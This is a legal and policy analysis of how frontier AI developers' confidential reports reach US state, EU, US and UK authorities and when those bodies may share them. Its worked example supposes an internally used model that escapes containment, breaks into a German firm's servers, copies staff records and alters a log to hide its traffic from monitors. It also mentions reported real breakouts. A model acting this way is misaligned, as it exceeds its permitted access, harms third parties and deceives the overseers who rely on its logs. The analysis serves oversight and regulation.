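# Sharing confidential frontier AI reports between agencies and across borders

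## Confidential reports on frontier models and the authorities that receive them

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and governments have begun to require or negotiate written evidence from them about the models' dangers. The companies publish some of this evidence on their websites and give the rest in confidence to public bodies, such as an emergency-management office in California, a department of the European Commission, or a testing institute in the United States or Britain. No single body receives all of it, so one authority may want to share what it holds with another. Statutes, agreements with developers, and caution about leaks limit when it can do so.

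### Frontier developers and internal use

Companies of this kind are called frontier developers, and each law defines them differently. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must report on internal risks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the EU uses a lower computing threshold and can also designate smaller models directly. A company can therefore be required to provide documents to the EU about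 a model for which California requires none.

Internal use is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. Developers may use a model this way for ordinary coding or to train and check the next one. SB 53 does not define internal use, but it defines deployment as letting someone outside the company use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. Giving a model to an outsider, such as a government tester, mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

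A model can do harm before it is released, so regulators have reason to take an interest before then. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, this led the White House to briefly consider a government review of the most capable systems before release. By November, *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed as documented facts that models had exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A model can do either before release. The paper also raises a slower-moving concern, that AI might come to automate AI research entirely, and much of that work would happen inside the developer.

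California's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, where these could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. One of the listed routes to such harm is a model evading its developer's control.

### What the documents contain

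California's internal-use risk summary concerns unreleased models most directly. A large frontier developer sends the state only a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, and keeps the assessment itself. Even a summary can reveal that an unannounced model exists and roughly what it can do, which would interest competitors, as well as where the company has trouble supervising it, which would interest attackers.

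Incident reports vary widely in how much they reveal. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain statement of the incident, and whether it involved internal use. Reports are much more detailed under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. These reports include a root-cause analysis with the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. If the developer has not yet fixed the fault, this analysis is close to a set of instructions for repeating the incident. The reports also identify the victim or affected group.

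The same Code provides for the longest of these documents. A signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes its general approach to managing risk, and a Model Report for each model it places on the market (several models may share one). The Model Report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes its evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability. It also covers plans for the next six months and any research findings that change the general level of risk, such as a new architecture or a cheaper way to train across many sites. Those findings may be worth more to a rival laboratory than everything else in the report. The evaluation samples can be hazardous whoever reads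 them, because they may include good answers to test questions about weapons.

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except that a developer may remove information if national security laws that apply to it require the removal. US national security law could therefore require an American company to withhold information from the AI Office before governments even consider sharing the report with each other.

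A government institute writes its own test results after a developer gives it access, so a single document can contain both the company's secrets and the government's methods. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US institute had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that the arrangements allow for model versions with reduced safeguards, testing in classified settings and evaluators from other agencies. These results can show how a model behaves without safeguards. They can also show which threats the government tests for, which a developer or hostile state could exploit.

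Security details usually appear in the other documents. The most sensitive ones concern the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, because anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model. Samwald and colleagues have signatories name the attackers they are defending against, including insiders, describe each protection, and attach any available report from an outside security review. Someone planning a theft would look for these details first, but an authority judging the danger of a model's behaviour may not need them at all.

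### Authorities that can compel reports and authorities that need consent

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and internal-use risk summaries through a secure portal linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The law requires developers to file these documents, but Cal OES cannot fine anyone. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to file, for up to $1 million per violation.

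The AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It still prefers to begin with informal compliance talks. There is some evidence that it needed these powers. In March 2026 an official told Bertuzzi (2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*) that larger providers, whose models matter most here, had been hesitant to share information, even through an already mandatory summary of training data. This is one official's impression. Staffing is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the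 office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes how enforcement in the EU is split among several bodies. These include the AI Office and national authorities, usually the market surveillance authorities that police products in each member state. The national authorities can request data themselves, and signatories of the Code send them incident reports where the law provides for it, but only the AI Office receives the full Model Report.

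The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both depend on voluntary agreements with developers to test models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026; Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a statutory basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both institutes were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025, so older agreements may use their former names.

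Outsiders currently have trouble finding out who would read a report sent to CAISI. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

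Whether a developer discloses information under compulsion or by consent also affects how that information can be shared. A statute that compels a report usually sets rules on who else may see it, and the developer cannot change them. When a developer voluntarily hands over a model to a testing institute, their agreement largely sets those rules, and the developer can decline to cooperate next time. The institute therefore has a practical reason to guard what it holds, even where no law forbids sharing it.

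### Publication, confidential disclosure and transfer

"Disclosing" a report can mean any of three acts, which carry different risks and fall under different rules. A developer can publish the report or give it to one authority in confidence. That authority (the originating authority) can then pass it to another (the receiving authority).

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework on their websites, from which they may redact trade secrets or security details. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but that duty alone does not require them to send it to the state. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go to Cal OES in confidence. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can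 obtain an incident report through a records request, though legislators and the Governor may see it, perhaps without the parts that companies call trade secrets.

The exemption from public-records requests removes the public's right to demand the document. It neither forbids nor authorises sharing the document between agencies, though an official could easily misread "exempt from disclosure" as a ban on such sharing.

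The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci makes a related complaint in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, that the EU AI Act fails to separate public disclosure, which can expose a firm to copying, from confidential disclosure to a regulator under a duty of secrecy. He believes that firms will exploit the confusion by invoking trade secrets against the regulator. The distinction is sound and the worry is reasonable, but he overstates what the Act gives firms. *Article 78* places the duty of confidentiality on the authorities and gives companies no right to refuse a request. Gauci treats the words "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, but they limit what authorities may ask for. Separate paragraphs cover exchanges between authorities and with regulators outside the EU. His better point is that Article 78 provides no procedure for settling disputes over whether something is a trade secret. He finds part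 of an answer in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a data-protection case of February 2025 in which, on his account, the EU's Court of Justice left that decision to authorities and courts rather than the company.

Confidentiality can also make sharing easier, because an authority that expects its counterpart to leak a report is unlikely to send it. *Recital 167*, on the European Commission's site, justifies the duty of secrecy by the need for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at Union and national level.

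### Four questions for every transfer

An official who holds a confidential report and has a request for it, or a reason to offer it, needs answers to four questions, in this order:

1. Does the originating authority have the power to share the report?
2. Does any term forbid the transfer or attach conditions to it?
3. Can the receiving authority protect the report, including from public-records requests?
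4. What may the receiving authority then do with it?

The power to share comes first because a public body needs a legal basis for handling other people's confidential information, and a basis for one document may not cover another. California's transfer clause covers incident reports and reports from employees who raise safety concerns, but it does not mention internal-use risk summaries, even though they arrive through the same portal. Under the clause, Cal OES "may" transmit an incident report, so a federal agency can ask for one but cannot use the clause to require it.

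Conditions on sharing a report can come from a statute, a contract or a promise to the developer. Before transmitting a report, Cal OES must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the decision remains with the office. The EU sets a firmer condition, allowing confidential information to go to regulators abroad only if a confidentiality arrangement with them already exists. For test results, the condition may be a clause in an unpublished agreement. A waiver, in which the developer consents to sharing with a named authority, can remove an obstacle that exists for the developer's benefit, but it cannot declassify a document or give an agency a statutory power it lacks.

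A shared report's protection depends on the law and practice of the place that receives it. SB 53 exempts reports only from the California Public Records Act. Once a copy reaches a federal agency, federal law determines whether a journalist or competitor can obtain it, and the originating authority needs to know whether they can before sending it. The receiving authority also needs secure systems and some control over its staff. Cal OES must restrict reports on internal use to personnel with a specific need to know, and sending them to an agency without a comparable rule would undo that restriction.

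Use is the easiest of the four to neglect because the document has already arrived. A receiving authority might want to open an investigation, warn the operators of a power grid, design a better test, or pass the report to a third body. A purpose limit may allow some of these uses and rule out others. Under Article 78, for example, authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Onward sharing needs particular care because the originating authority has usually checked the safeguards of only one recipient and may have no agreement with the next. It therefore has to settle whether the receiving authority may pass the report on, and to whom, before it sends the first copy.

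## Establishing which authority holds what about an internally used model

An official can ask for a report only if some authority has received it, so the first step is to list which authorities hold which reports. For a released model, the developer's publications help by showing that the model exists and roughly what the company tested. A model that stays inside the company leaves much less evidence. California's public transparency reports are due when a developer deploys a model, and the EU Code's Model Reports are due when a signatory places one on the market. Neither event happens with a purely internal model, so the official has to work out from the reporting duties which documents probably exist and who received them.

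Most of these duties are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandates to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California enacted its law that September, and the duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. Of the three states, only California could therefore have received a mandatory report about anything that happened in 2026.

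### An example

Suppose a large frontier developer keeps all its staff and servers in California. It trains a model large enough for SB 53 to cover, decides not to release it, and uses it to design and run AI experiments. In early February 2027 the model escapes the isolated environment meant to contain one experiment. It logs in to a German engineering firm's servers with a password it found online and copies some files, including staff records. Nobody is hurt, and the firm loses about €2 million. On 10 February the developer's engineers discover the break-in and notice that the model had altered a log that would have shown them its outgoing traffic. At the end of March the developer finishes its quarterly summary of the risks from internal use.

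The case could produce two documents, the risk summary and an incident report, but it is not clear that anyone has to write the incident report.

### California's summaries and incident reports

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The company can choose another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, without the office's agreement, so an official needs to know which schedule the company follows to tell whether a summary is late.

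Because the duty is to summarise "any" assessment, a company that has made none has nothing to summarise, and SB 53 doesn't list the internal models that a company must assess. It addresses this indirectly, through the published safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The company must then comply with the framework. A company that interprets "extensively" narrowly could probably use a model for some time before it had anything to send.

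Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours, but to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, which may be a police force. The most urgent reports may therefore go first to an authority other than Cal OES.

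Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

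The break-in at the German firm injured nobody and cost far less than the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the model had done nothing more than escape and copy the files, the company would not have had to report the incident to California. A company also does not have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with them.

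The altered log changes this because the model hid its traffic from the people monitoring it while running an AI experiment that nobody had designed to elicit deception. The remaining question is whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that judgement first, and reasonable engineers could disagree about it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a review of reporting rules for models that break out of containment, concluded that no breakout up to November 2026 had clearly met the state definition. In the example, the company decides that its incident does qualify and files by 25 February.

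Cal OES might also hear about the break-in from someone else, because its reporting mechanism is open to the public. The German firm could try to file its own report if it has worked out what attacked it. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. A risk summary is a poor substitute for either kind of report, because it summarises assessments and need not mention individual incidents.

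### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exists in two versions, and officials need the later one. The Governor signed the original in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one much closer to California's law. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

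As enacted, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security the main recipient of developers' reports. Developers must also send incident reports to the state's Attorney General, so two Illinois authorities will each hold an original of the same report. Risk summaries go only to the agency.

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so the €2 million break-in would raise the same difficulty in each. They differ from California mainly in timing. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, a formal determination that one has occurred also starts the 72 hours. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, which leaves a company more room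 to investigate before deciding whether it has discovered one. In the example, Illinois's deadline would fall around 13 February, twelve days before California's, and the earlier report would probably contain less information. Both states also require a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life, with the same loose choice of recipient as in California.

Summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months in both states. A company that wants a different schedule in New York needs the office's agreement. Illinois's wording is unclear. The developer specifies the schedule and communicates it in writing "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could mean that the agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. Illinois gives companies until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks, but the duty to send summaries has no separate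 start date, so it begins when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first summaries could arrive by the end of March 2027.

The two laws also differ in geographical reach, which could determine whether a report exists. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model whose staff, users and servers are all in California falls outside it. If its developer opened a Manhattan office and researchers there began sending the model experiments to run, the developer would struggle to argue that the model was not operating partly in New York.

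Illinois's reporting sections contain no such limit. Read literally, they require any large frontier developer to send Illinois its summaries and incident reports, wherever the model runs. Courts usually presume that a state statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state, so the Californian company could argue that it need not send anything. But a cautious company may file everywhere, so Illinois may hold copies even if the model runs only in another state.

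In both states, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the receiving office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. An official can quickly check this list to see which companies acknowledge having frontier models in that state, although it will not name individual models. The statement also gives the office a named contact at the company.

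A future federal rule could divert incident reports from the states. All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by complying with a designated federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require any report to the state. Only New York requires the developer to send it a copy at the same time as the federal report. In California, a designation could mean that Cal OES stops receiving incident reports but still receives quarterly summaries. In Illinois, complying with the federal standard can replace compliance with the whole Act, including the summaries, but only if the standard also requires equivalent outside audits. This is hypothetical for now because, as Fischer and Presta point out, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

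### The EU's incident reports

EU law has no equivalent of the quarterly summary. A signatory's Safety and Security Framework may touch on internal models in general, and the plans in a Model Report may reveal something about the next model, but neither regularly states the risks from internal use. The AI Office has to request such a statement if it wants one.

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

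The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for these reports according to the harm, while the Act itself specifies no number of days. A signatory has two days to report after becoming aware of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The AI Office may therefore hold several versions of one report, so an official who is offered a copy should ask for its date.

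The German case most resembles a cybersecurity breach, which would make the first report due on 15 February, but it is less clear that the Act requires a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list hacking as such. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

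Commentators disagree even about a well-known case. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report its models' July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, but that future incidents may escape the duty. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the definition arguably did not cover the break-in. In the example, the copied staff records strengthen the case for reporting, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in EU law. If the model had stolen only engineering drawings, the AI Office would be left arguing over whether €2 million is serious harm to property.

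### Does the AI Act reach a model that is not on the market?

All of this assumes that the AI Act applies to the model. The Act regulates products, and the developer in the example has never offered the model to anybody. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, collected the competing views on this question after several models broke out of tests that year.

The Commission told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The Act partly supports this, since Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. But the Act's definition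 of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". These provisions are much harder to reconcile for a model that the company never means to sell than for one it eventually sells, whose early risks form part of the history of a regulated product.

The Commission has a better argument for some internal models. Its guidelines treat everything the same company later develops from one large pre-training run as part of a single model's life cycle. If the research model is a further-trained version of one the company already sells in Europe, the Commission would consider it already on the market, and the exclusion for research before market release would not apply. An official should first ask whether this is the case, because the answer may settle whether the AI Office considers itself entitled to a report.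 The guidelines do not bind a court on this point either.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers on the other side rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development, which they believe puts testing outside the Act's scope. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious. He told Soares he saw no clear consensus, and stressed that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market".

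The exemption in Article 2(8) covers research, testing or development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A company whose model misbehaves in a laboratory test therefore has a strong case for claiming the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

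Long-term internal use is harder to bring under the exemption. If a company has no plan to release a model and its staff use it every day, it is odd to call that use a stage before release. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties can apply if either condition is not met.

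The research model in the example might fail both conditions. Its experiments feed into the company's next commercial model, so the AI Office could argue that they are essential to a product. The company would reply that customers buy the next model, and that many tools contribute to a product without being essential to it. The theft of staff records bears on people's rights, but a burglary is hard to describe as one of the company's internal processes. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles do not contain.

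A reading between these two would exempt laboratory testing but apply the Act once a model escapes testing and affects the EU market. Although this is appealing because it would cover the German break-in without making the EU supervise every experiment in California, the Act's wording gives it little support. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The condition on people's rights in Recital 97 is a better basis for this reading, but it would cover only some escapes.

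This reading would also be of limited use to an official listing what each authority holds. If the Act applies only once the model has escaped, the AI Office might receive an incident report, but it would have no right to any earlier document about the model's risks.

Based on the text, the case for exemption looks stronger for a model with its own pre-training run that the company has never offered to anyone, while the Commission's view looks stronger where the internal model is a version of one already on sale. Even if the Commission won, restricting the model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it would achieve nothing if nobody outside the company can obtain it. Orders to reduce the risk would matter more.

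The AI Office may still hold documents that the Act did not clearly oblige anyone to send. After the breakouts of summer 2026, it sent developers formal requests for information. According to Constantin, these partly concerned whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company may well answer without first disputing the Act's scope. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the office may hold material it has not yet analysed. Asking the AI Office what it has received is sensible under any reading of the Act.

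### Testing agreements and the White House Accord

CAISI and UK AISI hold only what developers chose to give them and what their own tests found. CAISI's agreements provide for evaluation before public release. According to CSIS, a June 2026 executive order also set up only voluntary access to models before deployment. A company that does not plan to release a model may have no particular occasion to offer it for evaluation.

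CAISI is worth asking because it has tested some unreleased models. But a test from the previous autumn would cover only what the research model could do in CAISI's conditions, not the February break-in or how the company supervised the model day to day. An official should also ask which version CAISI tested, because the company may have trained the model further since then. The same questions apply to UK AISI.

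The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may be less of a source of reports than it first appears. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

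The Accord set no dates, but the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

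None of these dated commitments includes sending a report to the government. An auditor might write the most useful account of the research model or the February incident, but that account could stay with the company and its auditor. An official who wants it would have to ask the company or find an authority with the power to demand it.

Illinois will go further from 2028, when large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the sections on safety frameworks and internal-use summaries. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must send a redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, a period that is hard to apply to a model the company never deploys.

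### Who would hold what in the example

The table assumes that the developer signed the EU Code and the White House Accord, judged the altered log serious enough to report in the United States, and follows the default quarterly schedule. The dates are deadlines in 2027.

| Body | Internal-use risk summary | Developer's incident report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cal OES | Yes, end of March | Yes, 25 February |
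| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | No, unless the model also operates in New York | No, unless the model also operates in New York |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Yes on a literal reading, end of March | Yes on a literal reading, 13 February |
| Illinois Attorney General | No | Yes on a literal reading, 13 February |
| EU AI Office | No, unless it asks and the company agrees or must comply | Disputed; 15 February if the duty applies |
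| German national authority under the AI Act | No | Only if the duty applies and a report there is "appropriate" |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Only if the company volunteers it | Only if the company volunteers it |
| External auditor under the Accord (a private firm) | Possibly, if the company shows it | Possibly, if the company shows it |

Only the Cal OES row is reasonably certain, and half of it depends on the developer's judgement about a log file. Without the alteration, every US entry in the right-hand column would be "no". The European dispute would remain, because the EU's definition of a serious incident does not depend on whether the model deceived anyone.

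The German firm may also have filed a notice about the break-in. EU data-protection law would normally require it to tell its data-protection authority about the stolen staff records within 72 hours of learning of the theft, unless it judged that the theft was unlikely to put its staff at risk. The notice might say only that an unknown intruder used a valid password. Cal OES could then hold an explanation of the break-in while the German authority held the evidence of the damage, with neither aware of the other's file.

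California's public reporting would not connect them. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information is anonymised and aggregated. The February break-in would probably first appear there in 2028, without the names of the company or the firm.

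## Passing a report between agencies inside the United States

In the example, Cal OES receives an incident report on 25 February 2027 and a summary of internal-use risks at the end of March. A federal agency that studies hacking by AI models would have good reason to want both. California law expressly lets Cal OES send the incident report, but whether it may send the summary is debatable. The summary may be the only official description of a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

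### What California lets Cal OES transmit

Section 22757.13(e) of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies".

"The federal government" is unqualified, so it covers CAISI, the FBI and, read literally, Congress. "Appropriate state agencies" probably means only California's own agencies, because California statutes normally use such words that way. Cal OES would therefore have a weak legal basis for using this clause to send a report to New York or Illinois. The list does not include city police departments or foreign authorities.

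The clause applies to an incident report no matter who wrote it. If the German engineering firm filed its own account through the public reporting mechanism, Cal OES could pass that on too.

The law is harder to apply when it is unclear whether the event was a critical safety incident. The developer in the example filed because its model had altered a log, but Cal OES might conclude that this did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone reading the law strictly could then argue that the document was never a "report of a critical safety incident", so neither the power to transmit nor the exemption from public-records requests applied to it. That reading would penalize companies for filing when in doubt. It makes more sense to apply both provisions to any document filed as an incident report.

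Employee reports could reveal more than the company's own. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are the most likely to know that a company is having trouble supervising an internal model. They can report to the Attorney General, who may pass the report to the federal government, or directly to a federal authority. Their account can therefore reach a federal agency even if the company's summary of the same trouble cannot.

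### The duty to "strongly consider" the risks

Cal OES and the Attorney General must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the statute does not explain how. It also does not require the sending office to consult the developer, remove sensitive passages or obtain a promise of confidentiality from the recipient. A developer that objected would probably have to persuade a court that the office had abused its discretion. The office's best defence would be a short memo, written before the transfer, that identifies the sensitive passages, who will read them and why those readers need them.

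In the example, the trade-secret risk is small, because the incident report need only contain a short, plain statement of what happened. The risk to the developer's cybersecurity could be serious if the report explains how the model escaped and the company has not yet fixed the vulnerability. Public safety could be a reason either to share the report or to withhold it. A leak would help anyone who wanted to repeat the break-in, but federal cyber defenders cannot look for the method elsewhere if they never hear of it.

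The need-to-know rule in subdivision (b)(2) also applies to this report. The rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", not only the quarterly summaries, and every incident report must state whether internal use was involved. Subdivision (e) lists the Legislature as a recipient, but sending the February report to every member would be hard to justify. Cal OES can satisfy both subdivisions by sending it to named officials who need it for a specific task.

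### The argument over internal-use risk summaries

The best evidence that Cal OES may not transfer a summary is that subdivision (e) omits reports of assessments of risk from internal use, while subdivision (f) includes them. Subdivision (f) exempts these reports, along with incident reports and employee reports, from the California Public Records Act. The drafters evidently knew how to include the summaries, and courts often infer from such a contrast that an omission was deliberate. The need-to-know rule supports the same conclusion, because it requires "all necessary precautions" to limit access.

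The bill's history slightly supports this side. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition, and one change removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Companies would instead send summaries to Cal OES, and the analysis describes those summaries as confidential. A developer could fairly argue that this confidentiality was part of the compromise.

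The first argument for allowing a transfer is that subdivision (e) does not contain the word "only." No provision of SB 53 forbids Cal OES from sharing a summary. The amendments removed a duty to publish, and giving a document to another agency in confidence is not publishing it. The need-to-know rule limits access to "personnel" who need the information, but does not say they must all work for Cal OES. The law's purpose is another argument for sharing. Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which government bodies check companies' claims about risk. An emergency-management office will struggle to check claims about an unreleased model without help from people who test models.

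These arguments show that a transfer is not expressly forbidden, but a California agency also needs the power to make one. If SB 53 doesn't provide it, Cal OES has to rely on its general powers, and the most promising are those of its cyber centre. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows that the portal for frontier developers' reports is on the centre's site. The centre's governing statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, makes it the hub for sharing cyber information with local, state and federal agencies. Its members include the Attorney General's office, the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The centre may share cyber threat information received from private companies if it preserves business confidentiality.

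This gives Cal OES a respectable basis for telling the FBI about a cyber threat it found in a summary, but a much weaker one for sending the whole summary. A passage on biological weapons, or on how the company supervises automated research, is not cyber threat information. Courts also tend to prefer a specific rule to a general one, and SB 53 has specific rules for these summaries. The FBI's membership of the centre does not entitle its representative to browse the portal, because the need-to-know rule still applies.

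The centre's statute also requires it, by 1 January 2027, to write a California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for sharing information about threats, including those from AI. Information about threat indicators or defensive measures that someone shares under the playbook may go only to approved state employees and contractors, "notwithstanding any other law". If the developer gave California the technical details of the February break-in under the playbook, Cal OES might be unable to send them to a federal agency, even though subdivision (e) would have allowed the transfer had they arrived in an incident report. Officials should therefore record which channel each document came through.

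The Attorney General has a better claim to a summary than any federal agency, because only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53 in court. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it would be strange if the only official who can act on a false summary could never read it. The Attorney General can demand the document from the company in an investigation, but courts can also infer that an agency has the powers it needs to make a law work. That principle supports letting the agency give the Attorney General a summary for a specific investigation.

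On balance, the reading that bars transfer is stronger for federal agencies, because the contrast between subdivisions (e) and (f) is hard to explain otherwise. The exceptions are a summary that the Attorney General needs for enforcement and, less certainly, information about a cyber threat extracted from a summary. The simplest solution is for Cal OES to ask the developer to send its own summary to CAISI, which SB 53 does not prohibit. A waiver addressed to Cal OES would be less useful, because it would not give the agency the authority to share the summary.

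### Protecting the public-records exemption

Cal OES can lawfully share an exempt report with another governmental agency without waiving the exemption under the Public Records Act, if the recipient agrees to treat the material as confidential. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505*, disclosing an exempt record to a member of the public does waive the exemption, and Cal OES might then have to release the record to everybody. When a governmental agency receives the material in confidence, only people whom the head of that agency has authorised in writing may obtain the information, and the agency may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law.

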